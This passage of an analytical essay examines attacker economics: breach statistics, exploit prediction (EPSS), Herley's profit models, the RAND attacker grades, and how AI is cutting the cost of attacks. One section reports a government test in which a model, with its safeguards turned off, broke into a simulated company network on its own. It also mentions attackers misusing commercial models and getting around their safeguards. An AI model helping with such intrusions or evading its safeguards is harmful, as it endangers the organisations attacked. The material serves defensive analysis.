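These figures are only indirect evidence, because an open flaw is not itself a breach. Verizon also found signs of recent exploitation for 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the catalog. Attackers were trying nearly half of the 991 almost every day, and four-fifths of those frequently tried flaws dated from before 2024. This attack traffic is weak evidence too, because an automated scan for an old flaw takes almost no effort and most of the machines it reaches may have been patched years ago. Criminal sales of network access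 are better evidence, because they involve break-ins that succeeded. Verizon examined offers from brokers who sell such access, including access gained through ProxyShell and ProxyLogon, two well-known sets of flaws. Most of these offers appeared two to three years after the flaws became public.

There is also strong evidence that zero-days matter. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 all began as zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) recorded a 180 percent increase in breaches that began with an exploited flaw, and linked it to MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and similar zero-days. According to Verizon's latest edition, attackers had used 29 percent of the catalog's flaws before public disclosure that year.

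If breaches were spread evenly across exploited flaws, zero-days would account for 29 percent of the 31 percent of breaches that Verizon traced to such flaws, or about 9 percent of all breaches. The true share could be higher, because criminals often use a zero-day against many companies at once before anyone can patch it. But even if every exploited flaw had been a zero-day, 69 percent of breaches would have begun in some other way.

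Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after a patch exists. At least four groups probably used the SAP flaw before the vendor issued a patch in April 2025, and six more used it afterward. For the Microsoft SharePoint flaw, the numbers were at least two before and three after. Quick patching would have stopped only the later groups. These figures count groups rather than victims, so they do not show whether more harm occurred before or after the patches.

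Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) gives Mandiant's estimate that the average time from patch to exploitation has fallen to minus seven days. An average can be negative even when most flaws are exploited after the patch, so this figure doesn't show that patches usually arrive too late. If attackers used nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would be minus seven. An organization that took three days to patch would be safe from nine of the ten, while one that took 43 days would be safe from none.

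The rise of exploited flaws therefore weakens the claim that attackers mostly rely on tricking people and stealing passwords, but it does much less to weaken the broader claim that they rely on a few familiar methods. It also gives absolutists little support, since defenders can't fix flaws they don't know about. Verizon advises keeping an inventory of internet-facing systems and having as few of them as possible, which limits the harm from zero-days without having to predict them.

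Attackers who use AI have so far mostly asked it for help with familiar methods. Verizon studied 793 attackers whom the AI company Anthropic had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the techniques they sought help with were rare, meaning that a standard public catalog listed at most one hacking tool that used them. But this method could not detect techniques missing from the catalog, and the study left out attackers Anthropic had not caught. Verizon warned that AI was changing so fast that the assessment might be out of date by publication.

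### How few flaws attackers use

The absolutist demand to fix every published flaw makes little sense because the flaws are not equally dangerous. Mertens (2026), in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS*, puts the number of new ones at about 110 a day. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study, found that only about 6 percent of published flaws had ever shown signs of exploitation. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* counts 13,807 exploited flaws, and Nucleus Security's *Five Key Findings from the Inaugural EPSS Report* counts 237,687 published ones. Fewer than 5 percent of the exploited flaws reached more than a tenth of organizations.

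CISA's catalog is much smaller. It held 1,484 flaws at the end of 2025, well under 1 percent of all those published, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026). GCVE's *KEV catalogs* shows how much such counts depend on who is looking for attacks. One list, compiled from a worldwide network of decoy computers, has 1,307 entries, and another has 2,804. Decoys are good at catching attackers who scan the whole internet but may miss one who uses a flaw against a single embassy, so the 6 percent is a minimum.

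Defenders also need to know which flaws attackers will use next. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), developed by the Cyentia Institute, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. It updates the estimate daily using records of real attacks and other data. Older scoring systems mostly rate the other part of expected loss, which is how severe the harm would be if someone exploited the flaw.

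The Cyentia Institute found that patching only the flaws with a score of at least 10 percent would cover 80 percent of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and that attackers exploited about half of the flaws this rule selected. Suppose attackers will exploit 60 out of 1,000 flaws. A defender following the rule would patch 96 flaws, including 48 of the 60. That is less than a tenth of the work of patching all 1,000, but it would leave 12 of the exploited flaws unpatched.

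Organizations that leave most known exploited flaws open for a week are not going to patch all 1,000 promptly, so some flaws will wait whatever the policy is, though an absolutist would object to the 12. EPSS gives these organizations a basis for choosing which flaws can wait. Anyone can also test its predictions by checking after 30 days whether attackers used about a tenth of the flaws with a score of 10 percent. Herley complained that most security advice allowed no such test.

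EPSS scores only published flaws, so it doesn't cover zero-days. Its estimates are also averages across all potential targets, so a flaw that criminals ignore could still be the one an intelligence agency uses against a particular ministry.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, appeared in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that this figure is ransomware's share of the attacks that succeeded, were noticed, and reached Verizon in enough detail to count, not an organization's chance of suffering a ransomware attack. The percentages don't show how many organizations went unharmed.

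Breach data also leave out the attacks that defenses stopped. In Mandiant's data, the share of breaches that began with email phishing fell from 22 percent in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025. Attackers may have lost interest, or filters may have improved. If filters improved, a company that dropped its filter because phishing now causes few breaches would be exposed to the attacks the filter had been stopping. Verizon's data from email filters suggest that attackers have not lost interest, since plain phishing made up 80 percent of the attacks that the filters blocked. When a type of attack causes few breaches, the defense against it may be unnecessary or may work very well, and a defender cannot determine which from breach data alone.

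Some successful attacks are missing from breach data because the intruders hid. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and 14 percent of the victims in Mandiant's cases learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, and the median espionage intrusion in 2025 lasted 122 days before discovery, compared with 14 days for all intrusions. About 6 percent of all the intrusions had lasted more than a year. Verizon's review of the year mentions a group linked to China that kept its access to a network for four years. These durations include only intrusions that were eventually discovered.

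Espionage accounts for about 13 percent of breaches in Verizon's data, but it was a motive in 71 percent of breaches at utilities and only 2 percent in healthcare. If spies prefer zero-days and other methods that leave few traces, the data will understate how often attackers use them. Verizon's margin of error for breaches, 0.9 percentage points, covers only random sampling error and not gaps like this, which Verizon acknowledges separately. The evidence that attackers mostly use mundane methods is therefore good for crime but much weaker for espionage.

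### Rare disasters and supply chains

A count of breaches gives a clinic that lost 500 records the same weight as a carmaker that had to stop production. In September 2025, a ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover shut its factories for five weeks. Verizon cites an estimated loss of £1.9 billion and says the disruption affected about 5,000 other organizations. The median ransom in Verizon's data was $139,875, although a ransom is only part of what an attack costs. Such losses are heavy-tailed, so a few attacks can cost more than thousands of typical ones.

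Simple attacks can do great damage. Verizon added its pretexting category partly because a number of high-profile ransomware attacks had begun with pretexting. Since pretexting accounts for only 6 percent of breaches, a company that ranked its defenses by how often each type of attack occurs would put the help desk near the bottom.

Very rare events may not appear in the data. A disaster that happens on average once in 20 years has a 95 percent chance of being absent from any one year's data. If that chance is the same every year, the disaster has a 38 percent chance of being absent from all 19 editions of Verizon's study, so its absence would be weak evidence that it could not happen.

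Supply-chain compromises, in which an intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, are the clearest exception to the ordinary pattern. Verizon reports that third parties were involved in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent, but it defines involvement very broadly. It counts most breaches that began with a flaw in a vendor's product, even if the victim had failed to install the patch. It also counts thefts of data from a company that stored it for the victim, and intrusions through a supplier's connection. Mandiant's narrower category, in which the attacker uses a foothold at one organization to get into others, accounts for 5 percent of its cases.

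The rarest form is a back door hidden in software that customers have good reason to trust. Verizon gives the SolarWinds attack as an example. A customer who installs updates promptly, as nearly everyone advises, may install the back door sooner. Neither patching figures nor EPSS scores would reveal it, because the back door comes in the vendor's own release.

In a more recent case, attackers stole digital keys from Drift, a sales tool made by Salesloft, and used them to copy customers' data from Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The victims included Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler, so skill at defending their own networks was evidently not enough. Yet Verizon found that many of the year's well-known cloud breaches came down to missing second factors, keys that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. A breach that looks unusual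 to the customer can begin with a common failure at the supplier, which the customer has little power to fix.

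## Why are most possible attacks never carried out?

Attackers are known to have used only about 6 percent of published software flaws, and most people who neglect their security are not regularly harmed. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that attackers do less harm than they could because an attack that is easy to carry out against one person can still lose money as a business. A criminal who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

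An attacker who targets one person needs to find only that person's weakest point, but an attacker who targets a crowd has to recover the cost of the whole campaign from the few people who fall for it. If most people are careful, the campaign may lose money even though some people are easy to rob, in which case the careless benefit from other people's precautions.

### The profit condition

In his paper on cybercrime and scale, Herley writes the constraint on a criminal who wants money as

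E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average includes the attacks that fail. If one attack in 50 succeeds and a success brings in $1,000, the average gain is $20, so the attacker makes a profit only if each attempt costs less than $20. The cost covers finding the victim and turning access into money as well as breaking in.

The condition no longer limits attackers in two extreme cases. If the gain is unlimited, any cost is worth paying, and if attacks cost nothing, any chance of success is worth taking. The binary model then applies again. Some attacks on ciphers come close to the second case, because an attacker who has found a method can repeat it at almost no cost.

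Criminals' gains are finite, and Herley argues that their costs matter too, though many people treat them as negligible. If attacks were free, he argues, criminals would attack everybody all the time, and spam would crowd out all other traffic. A script may find dozens of victims in one day, but there is no obvious reason why it should find dozens more the next day and the day after.

These arguments show that costs are not zero, but a very small cost may constrain an attacker very little. What matters is the cost relative to the gain. In Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, d is the density of viable targets, meaning the share of people who would yield more than the attack costs. Attacking everybody is profitable when

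d > C ÷ (G + C),

where G is the net gain from a viable target and C is the money lost on any other. If 1 percent of people are viable, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Spam meets this condition because sending another message costs almost nothing.

### Attacks that scale

A scalable attack is one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Sending a fraudulent email to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million. Viruses and malicious web pages scale the same way. The cost of a non-scalable attack rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each target takes some work. Examples are researching a victim's old school to answer a security question and standing close enough to watch someone type.

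Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, but Herley points out that few types of attack can be fully automated. Scalable attacks are also hard to hide, because a campaign that reaches millions of people alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals, who compete for the same victims.

Non-scalable attacks reach far fewer people, so they have to earn more from each. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) concludes that attackers who use them need value that is both visible and concentrated among a few people. Wealth and fame are distributed this way, which helps these attackers but also means most people are not worth the effort.

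Defenders can sometimes turn a scalable attack into a non-scalable one. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack tailored to one machine may fail on the next. A strict absolutist would give this change little credit because the flaw is still there, but it can make a mass attack unprofitable.

### Finding people worth attacking

A viable target must fall for the attack and also have money that the criminal can take and keep, so criminals cannot just work down a list of the world's richest people. They cannot see in advance whether someone meets either condition, so they have to guess from clues such as an address or an occupation.

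Suppose that the attacker can afford to continue only if a share T of attacks succeed. Herley shows that, when viable targets are rare, the clues must satisfy

(how common the clues are among viable targets) ÷ (how common they are among everyone else) ≥ T ÷ d.

If 1 person in 10,000 is a viable target (someone who would pay if attacked) and the attacker needs 1 attempt in 20 to succeed, the clues used to choose targets must be about 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else (0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500). If 1 in 1,000 other people matched the clues, about half of all viable targets would have to match them.

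Few tests separate people well enough for an attacker to reliably pick out viable targets. Herley points out that mammograms flag about 94 percent of women with cancer and 6.5 percent of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5, and doctors have had decades of data to improve them. An attacker can get a higher ratio by choosing only the most obvious targets, but then misses most of the viable ones.

The same clues also become less useful as viable targets become rarer. Clues that give a 90 percent chance of success when 1 person in 100 is viable give less than a 1 percent chance when 1 in 100,000 is. (Herley prints 0.09 percent, but his approximation breaks down at probabilities as high as 90 percent, and the exact answer is about 0.9.)

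Lower costs quickly weaken this protection. If attacks become a hundred times cheaper, the attacker in the example needs only 1 success in 2,000, and the ratio falls from 500 to 5, which mammograms already exceed. If attacks become 500 times cheaper, the ratio falls to 1, and the attacker can choose victims at random.

Herley also calculated how many viable targets a profit-seeking criminal would leave alone. In one example, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the criminal, shown one viable and one non-viable person, can pick the viable one 90 percent of the time. If 10 percent of people are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 82 percent of them and 18 percent of everyone else. If only 1 percent are viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 34 percent of them and 1.3 percent of everyone else. The tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the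 number of victims 24-fold. When viable targets are already very rare, a further tenfold drop can cut the number of victims a thousandfold.

So everybody can be vulnerable while almost nobody suffers an attack. Herley imagines 10,000 attacks, each working on a different 1 in 10,000 people. Every person is then a viable target for something, but if criminals had the same ability to choose victims and a success were worth 20 times the cost of an attack, they would profitably attack fewer than 1 percent of people. Under the binary model, everyone would be insecure.

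Criminals might learn to choose targets better, but Herley argues that they would need many examples of viable targets to learn what distinguishes them. When such targets are rare, finding the examples costs more than the criminals can earn. His exact numbers depend on assumed bell curves, because he had no data on how well real criminals choose their victims. The general result is more reliable, because attacking doubtful prospects always becomes less profitable as viable targets become rarer.

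### Why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria

The best-known application of this theory is to emails that offer a share of a fortune in return for help moving it, and then ask for money in advance. On a website that collected such emails, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and a further 34 percent mentioned another West African country. By then the scam was so notorious that Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed "Nigeria." Scammers could easily have named a different country, since they already made up details such as a dead official and a secret deposit box.

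Herley argues that scammers send ridiculous emails because sending them is nearly free but handling the replies takes a lot of work. The scammer has to correspond with everyone who answers, sometimes for a long time, and wastes that effort whenever someone becomes suspicious before paying. A plausible email would attract many such people, whereas a ridiculous one puts off everybody except the most gullible, who are the most likely to send money. The scammer gets fewer replies but earns more for the time spent on them.

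This explanation is ingenious but untested, since Herley did not compare the earnings of plausible and ridiculous letters. It suggests wasting scammers' time as a defense. Some hobbyists already answer the emails with no intention of paying, and banks could similarly create fake accounts for criminals to break into. Each decoy lowers the density of viable targets, and at low densities a small drop can greatly reduce the number of real victims.

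### Turning access into money

Breaking into an account is often easier than getting the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so a thief with a stolen password usually needs a money mule, who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that banks cannot reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than passwords, limits this kind of theft. He thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account.

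Other uses of a hacked computer paid even less. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could sell access to infected computers in rich countries for only $100 to $180 per thousand.

People often overlook the difficulty of getting money out of an account when they imagine how much worse an attack could have been. Hackers spent several hours breaking into the accounts of the journalist Mat Honan and erased several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they had not gone on to his online banking. Herley thinks he was almost certainly wrong, because the hackers would have struggled to get any money out.

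Herley's account is dated on ransomware. He mentioned it only as a possible strategy that works best on people without good backups, but it now appears in nearly half the breaches Verizon records. Ransomware gangs don't need to find a buyer or a money mule, because the victim pays them directly, and they usually demand payment in cryptocurrency, which banks can't reverse. Herley's argument that access is hard to turn into money therefore still applies to most home users' accounts, but much less to a company that cannot operate without its data.

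### The work-averse attacker

If attackers have to cover their costs, they should also avoid writing new attack code while the old code still earns money. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it. Their attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw. Using the exploit again costs little, but its value declines as people install patches. If N machines have the flaw at the start and λ is the rate of patching, the number still open after time t is

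N × e^(−λt).

An attacker does best by paying for a new exploit only when too few machines remain vulnerable to the current one for it to be profitable. A second exploit for the same version of the same program is an especially poor investment because it mostly opens machines that the first could already open.

The researchers tested these predictions with about two million attack signatures, which Symantec's security software recorded when it recognized attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first.

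Most of the predictions held. Attackers by far most often reused the same flaw, and about 20 percent of attacks that came 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than a repeat of the old one only after about 800 days. Attackers rarely used two flaws in the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first. This fits the model, since copying meant the second exploit took almost no extra work.

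For server software, Allodi and colleagues could not clearly distinguish attacks on a new version from attacks on a second flaw in the same version. Their full statistical model explained only about 13 percent of the variation in how many machines suffered a given pair of attacks. They acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern, even if those writers were working as hard as they could. Either way, the cost of writing exploits protects people. The age of the data matters much more, because the researchers extracted it in 2013 and the cost of writing code has since changed.

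Price also seems to affect which exploits criminals use. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Allodi joined a closed Russian forum after spending more than six months building a reputation in related communities. He found 38 exploit packages for sale, at prices from $100 to $8,000. An exploit at twice the price had about half the odds of being used on a mass scale. The study was observational, so part of this link may come from something else, such as age, since older exploits were cheaper.

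Allodi and colleagues think that a defender who blocks the one exploit in circulation may gain more than one who installs every update. Whether this holds depends heavily on the cost of the next exploit. In their model, when that cost falls to zero, the attacker becomes "all-powerful" and can switch to another flaw at any time.

### Has AI made attacks too cheap for the argument?

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test that bears on these costs. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute built a simulated company network, had experts review its security, and did not plant any way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every run without human help, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that there were 12 runs and that the quickest cost about $50. An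 earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

A gang that spent only $168 per attempt would break even if one attempt in 833 led to a payment of $139,875, the median ransom Verizon reported. If a human team charged $20,000 for the same work, the gang would need one payment in seven attempts.

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, whereas an attacker would have to get around them or use a weaker model. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that slightly older model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. The price of a break-in has fallen sharply, but criminals still pay more than $168 to break into a defended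 company.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not name the victims or the attackers. The warning is therefore evidence that such campaigns exist, but not of how much harm they have done.

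Herley's formula can be used to estimate how criminals might respond to lower costs. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 200 million are viable targets, that a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attack, and that the criminal can tell viable from non-viable people 95 percent of the time. The most profitable plan is to attack about 3,700 people, of whom about 70 will pay. If every cost falls a hundredfold and the gain stays the same, the most profitable plan is to attack 3.1 million people, of whom about 1,100 will pay. The number of victims rises 16-fold, and the number of people attacked rises more than 800-fold.

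The risk of running out of money before the first success also deters attackers, and cheaper attempts remove that deterrent. Herley described a criminal with $10,000 who pays $20 per attack and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. This criminal has a 60 percent chance of running out of money before the first success, even if the scheme would be very profitable in the long run. At two cents per attack, the same budget pays for 500,000 attempts. The blogger lucavauda argues in *Failure got cheap* that when costs fall a thousandfold, attackers no longer have to choose targets well and can rely on the number of attempts.

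That would be true if all the costs fell by the same factor. Suppose instead that technical work makes up four-fifths of an attack's cost and becomes a hundred times cheaper, while the cost of the human work stays the same. The total falls only to about a fifth of what it was. In the earlier example, the clues would then need to be about 104 times as common among viable targets, compared with 500 before and 5 if every cost had fallen a hundredfold.

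Getting hold of the money is the part of an attack most likely to stay expensive. A criminal who steals 1,100 bank passwords but has only enough money mules to empty 100 accounts gains nothing from the other 1,000. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bureau wants systems that contain intrusions automatically and, to protect this stage, a person to approve payments.

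AI may reduce some of the human work too. The Nigerian scammer's main work was conversation, which chatbots can now do. If Herley's explanation is right, scammers who use them have less reason to put off doubtful people, so their letters should become more believable. Software can also research a million people's pets or schools with much less effort than a person would need. Some attacks that Herley classed as non-scalable have probably become scalable, so everyone must now defend against them too.

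Basic defenses still matter, and neglecting them has become more dangerous. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel," and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack. In early November its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long," which attackers can now find and exploit on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

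Organizations could tolerate those flaws partly because attackers were work-averse, and many flaws stay open without causing harm because nobody has bothered to write an exploit. If AI makes exploits easy to write, much of that protection disappears. On this question, easier exploits move the sensible policy closer to the absolutist one, and a defender who relied on the old attack data would be too relaxed. Defenders can use AI as well, and Horne said it was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month.

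The simulated network was compromised even though it had been through a security review, which is a reason not to expect too much from basic defenses. But nobody was there to notice the intruder, so the test gives little evidence about defenses that detect an attack in progress, or about backups, which reduce the gain from ransomware without stopping the break-in.

### Attackers who do not want money

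The profit condition applies only to criminals who want money. Honan's attackers seem to have gained no money from him, but they still wiped his devices. Access is often enough for attackers who want attention or revenge, so the difficulty of turning it into money does not protect victims from them.

Spies do not need to make a profit either, but they have limited staff and must choose how to use them. An agency with enough experts to break into 20 ministries might break into 200 with AI. The NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Espionage could therefore spread to organizations that were not previously worth an expert's time.

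Data on mass attacks also provide little information about these attackers. Allodi notes that they adapt their methods to a particular victim, and doubts that assigning probabilities to their actions is meaningful. Herley limited his analysis to financial crime, and left open which people and organizations are most at risk from attackers with other motives.

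## Which attackers should a defense be built for?

The need to make a profit restrains criminals but not spies, stalkers or vandals, so a defender has to decide which of them to plan for. Researchers who design secure communications usually plan for an attacker with almost unlimited power. Some critics think this is pointless for nearly everyone. Several organizations have defined intermediate grades of attacker.

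### An attacker who controls the network

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defined the standard model of an attacker who controls the whole network. Dolev and Yao studied protocols, the fixed sequences of messages that computers exchange to communicate privately. Their protocols use public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message to Bob with his public key, but only Bob can decrypt it with his private key. The attacker, whom they call a saboteur, can read, block and alter any message. He is also an ordinary user who can start conversations with anyone, but he can't break the encryption itself.

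In one of their examples, Alice encrypts a secret to Bob and writes both their names on the outside of the message. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the secret with the sender's public key and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the secret with the saboteur's key, so the saboteur can read it without breaking any encryption.

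Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted part removes the flaw, and Dolev and Yao proved that the saboteur cannot break the repaired protocol. They then considered a version that also encrypts the secret a second time. The saboteur can break this version by starting two conversations with Alice and getting her to strip off the layers for him. Adding a protection can therefore make a system less safe, even when the encryption is perfect.

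This attacker suits proofs because a protocol allows only a few kinds of move, so a proof can cover every order in which the saboteur might make them. Planning for him also takes little effort. Adding a name to a message requires no work from users, while a flaw in a protocol exposes everyone who relies on it. Dolev and Yao classed a protocol as insecure even if the attack would work only after Alice started a conversation she might never start. According to the textbook chapter *The Dolev-Yao model*, researchers have used their attacker in "virtually all the work since."

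However, the proofs depend on assumptions, such as that nobody can tamper with the public list of keys and that only Bob knows his private key. A thief who tricks Bob into revealing his key is outside the model, so a proof shows only that, under these assumptions, an attacker can't get in by breaking the protocol itself.

### Mossad or not Mossad

In his humorous column *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014), then a researcher at Microsoft, compared assuming a working system of public keys to assuming that you can clone dinosaurs and stroll among them without getting eaten. Someone has to set up the list of keys and keep it accurate, which is very hard.

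In "This World of Ours," James Mickens jokingly divides attackers into Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and "not-Mossad." People need strong passwords to stop a former partner from reading their email. To stop organized criminals, they also need the sense not to click on suspicious links. Against Mossad, he suggests that people try magical amulets, or fake their own death and move into a submarine, but he expects them to lose anyway.

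Mickens was complaining about priorities. Researchers were studying how to attack pacemakers by radio, which threatens hardly anyone, while he still had no easy way to create strong passwords he could remember. But his classification of attackers is nearly as binary as the model Herley criticized. It leaves out disloyal employees, industrial spies and governments that buy spyware but lack Mossad's skill, and defenders can often stop these attackers.

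### Locks, police and punishment

Lampson (2004), in *Computer Security in the Real World*, set the modest goal of making computers as secure as other things in the real world and having people believe that they are. Fear of punishment already protects most houses and shops, so their locks need only deter casual intruders. Banks have spent a century making safe deposit boxes that resist determined thieves. The boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need that are valuable or hard to replace.

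Lampson also explains why computer specialists adopted a stricter standard, which ordinary organizations inherited even though it was meant for different attackers. Much of the specialists' early work was for national security, where the stakes are higher and no police or courts can punish a foreign attacker. The field also grew out of cryptography, which can be nearly perfect.

Lampson admits that punishment works less well online. Google warns that when the authorities break up a criminal group, others offering the same service quickly replace it. Protecting computers therefore depends more on locks than protecting houses does, though this doesn't mean the locks have to be perfect.

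### Grades of attacker

NIST's login rules have three levels of assurance. The lowest requires one factor, such as a password. The middle level requires two, and the highest requires a cryptographic key that resists phishing and cannot be copied off the device. Temoshok and colleagues say that an attacker needs more skill and resources to defeat a higher level, but they do not say which attackers each level should stop. No level is meant to stop users who willingly share their login details.

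Some companies offer stricter security settings for people at high risk. Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or a physical security key to log in. Apple's *Lockdown Mode support* describes a setting for "the very few individuals" whom sophisticated attackers might target because of who they are or what they do. It blocks most types of message attachment, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from people the user has not called in the past 30 days. It also turns off 2G phone service and keeps the device from automatically joining insecure WiFi networks. Ordinary calls and plain text messages still work. Lockdown Mode is off by default because its restrictions would annoy most people for little benefit.

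*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organization RAND, has the most explicit grading of attackers. It defines five classes of attacker by their resources and a security level to stop each one. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reproduce the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

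| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Examples of added defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, working for days | $1,000 | Standard security products, a second login factor |
| 2 | One capable professional, working for weeks | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals working for months, or an insider | $1 million | Restricted ways to use the weights, checks on staff, two independent layers of security |
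| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with methods unknown to the public | $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

These grades show which attacks a defender can ignore. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and judged eight of them feasible only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company worried about criminals and insiders doesn't need to defend against those eight. It does need to defend against most of the others, because RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software does not stop a bribed employee. Within a level, security is therefore close to Herley's binary model, in which an attacker needs only one opening.

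Protection at the upper levels is less certain. RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Some experts it consulted thought level 3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought, like Mickens, that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says only that even level 4 defenses would probably stop "most" standard operations. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

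Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same levels to research ideas, which are harder to protect because they exist in people's heads and conversations. The first two levels interfere little with daily work, and the third limits it noticeably. The top two would change how a company operates, for example by restricting researchers' travel. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2 if it thought spies were more likely to want the weights. The scheme describes what each choice requires but does not recommend one.

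### A clinic and a journalist

A small clinic and a journalist who reports on an authoritarian government face different attackers. Criminals want money from the clinic and will probably use a stolen password, a fraudulent message or an unpatched flaw. The government wants the names of the journalist's sources, and it may pay far more for them than any criminal could earn. Lampson lists five defensive strategies, and the clinic and the journalist should use them differently.

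| Strategy | Clinic | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate (keep everybody out) | Keep a backup disconnected from the network | Use a separate device for sources |
| Exclude (keep attackers out) | Install updates quickly and use logins that resist phishing | Do the same and turn on Lockdown Mode |
| Restrict (limit what an intruder can do) | Let staff open only the records they need | Avoid writing down sources' names |
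| Recover (undo the damage) | Test the backups regularly | Do not rely on this, because an exposed source stays exposed |
| Punish (catch the attacker) | Call the police, without expecting much | Do not rely on this, because the attacker may control the police |

Backups let the clinic reopen without paying a ransom, which also makes it a less profitable target. But for the journalist, a backup is another copy that somebody can steal, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that attackers get in. Criminals may also threaten to publish the clinic's patient records. Lampson notes that recovery does not protect secrecy, so the clinic should delete records that it no longer needs and may legally destroy.

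The clinic should not simply copy the journalist, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the clinic has 20 staff and a 5 percent chance each year of an attack that would cost $150,000, which is an expected loss of $7,500 a year. If updates, better logins and backups cost $3,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 percent, they reduce the expected loss by $6,000, to $1,500. Now suppose Lockdown Mode would take two minutes of each employee's working day. Over 250 days, at $30 an hour, that comes to $5,000 a year, so Lockdown Mode would not be worth it even if it stopped every remaining attack.

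The same two minutes a day add up to about 12 hours a year for the journalist. If the government has a 1 in 100 chance each year of hacking the phone, and Lockdown Mode would prevent it, the journalist spends about 1,200 hours for each attack prevented. A source imprisoned for five years because of such an attack would lose almost 44,000 hours. Most of the harm falls on the source, so a journalist who considered only their own risk might take too little care.

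### When state tools reach criminals

Criminals sometimes get the tools of intelligence agencies, which these examples assume they lack. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed. The WannaCry ransomware used it the next month and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. RAND also repeats a report that WannaCry hit 40 percent of health care organizations, which is hard to reconcile with so few computers. NotPetya used the same exploit in June and did far more costly damage.

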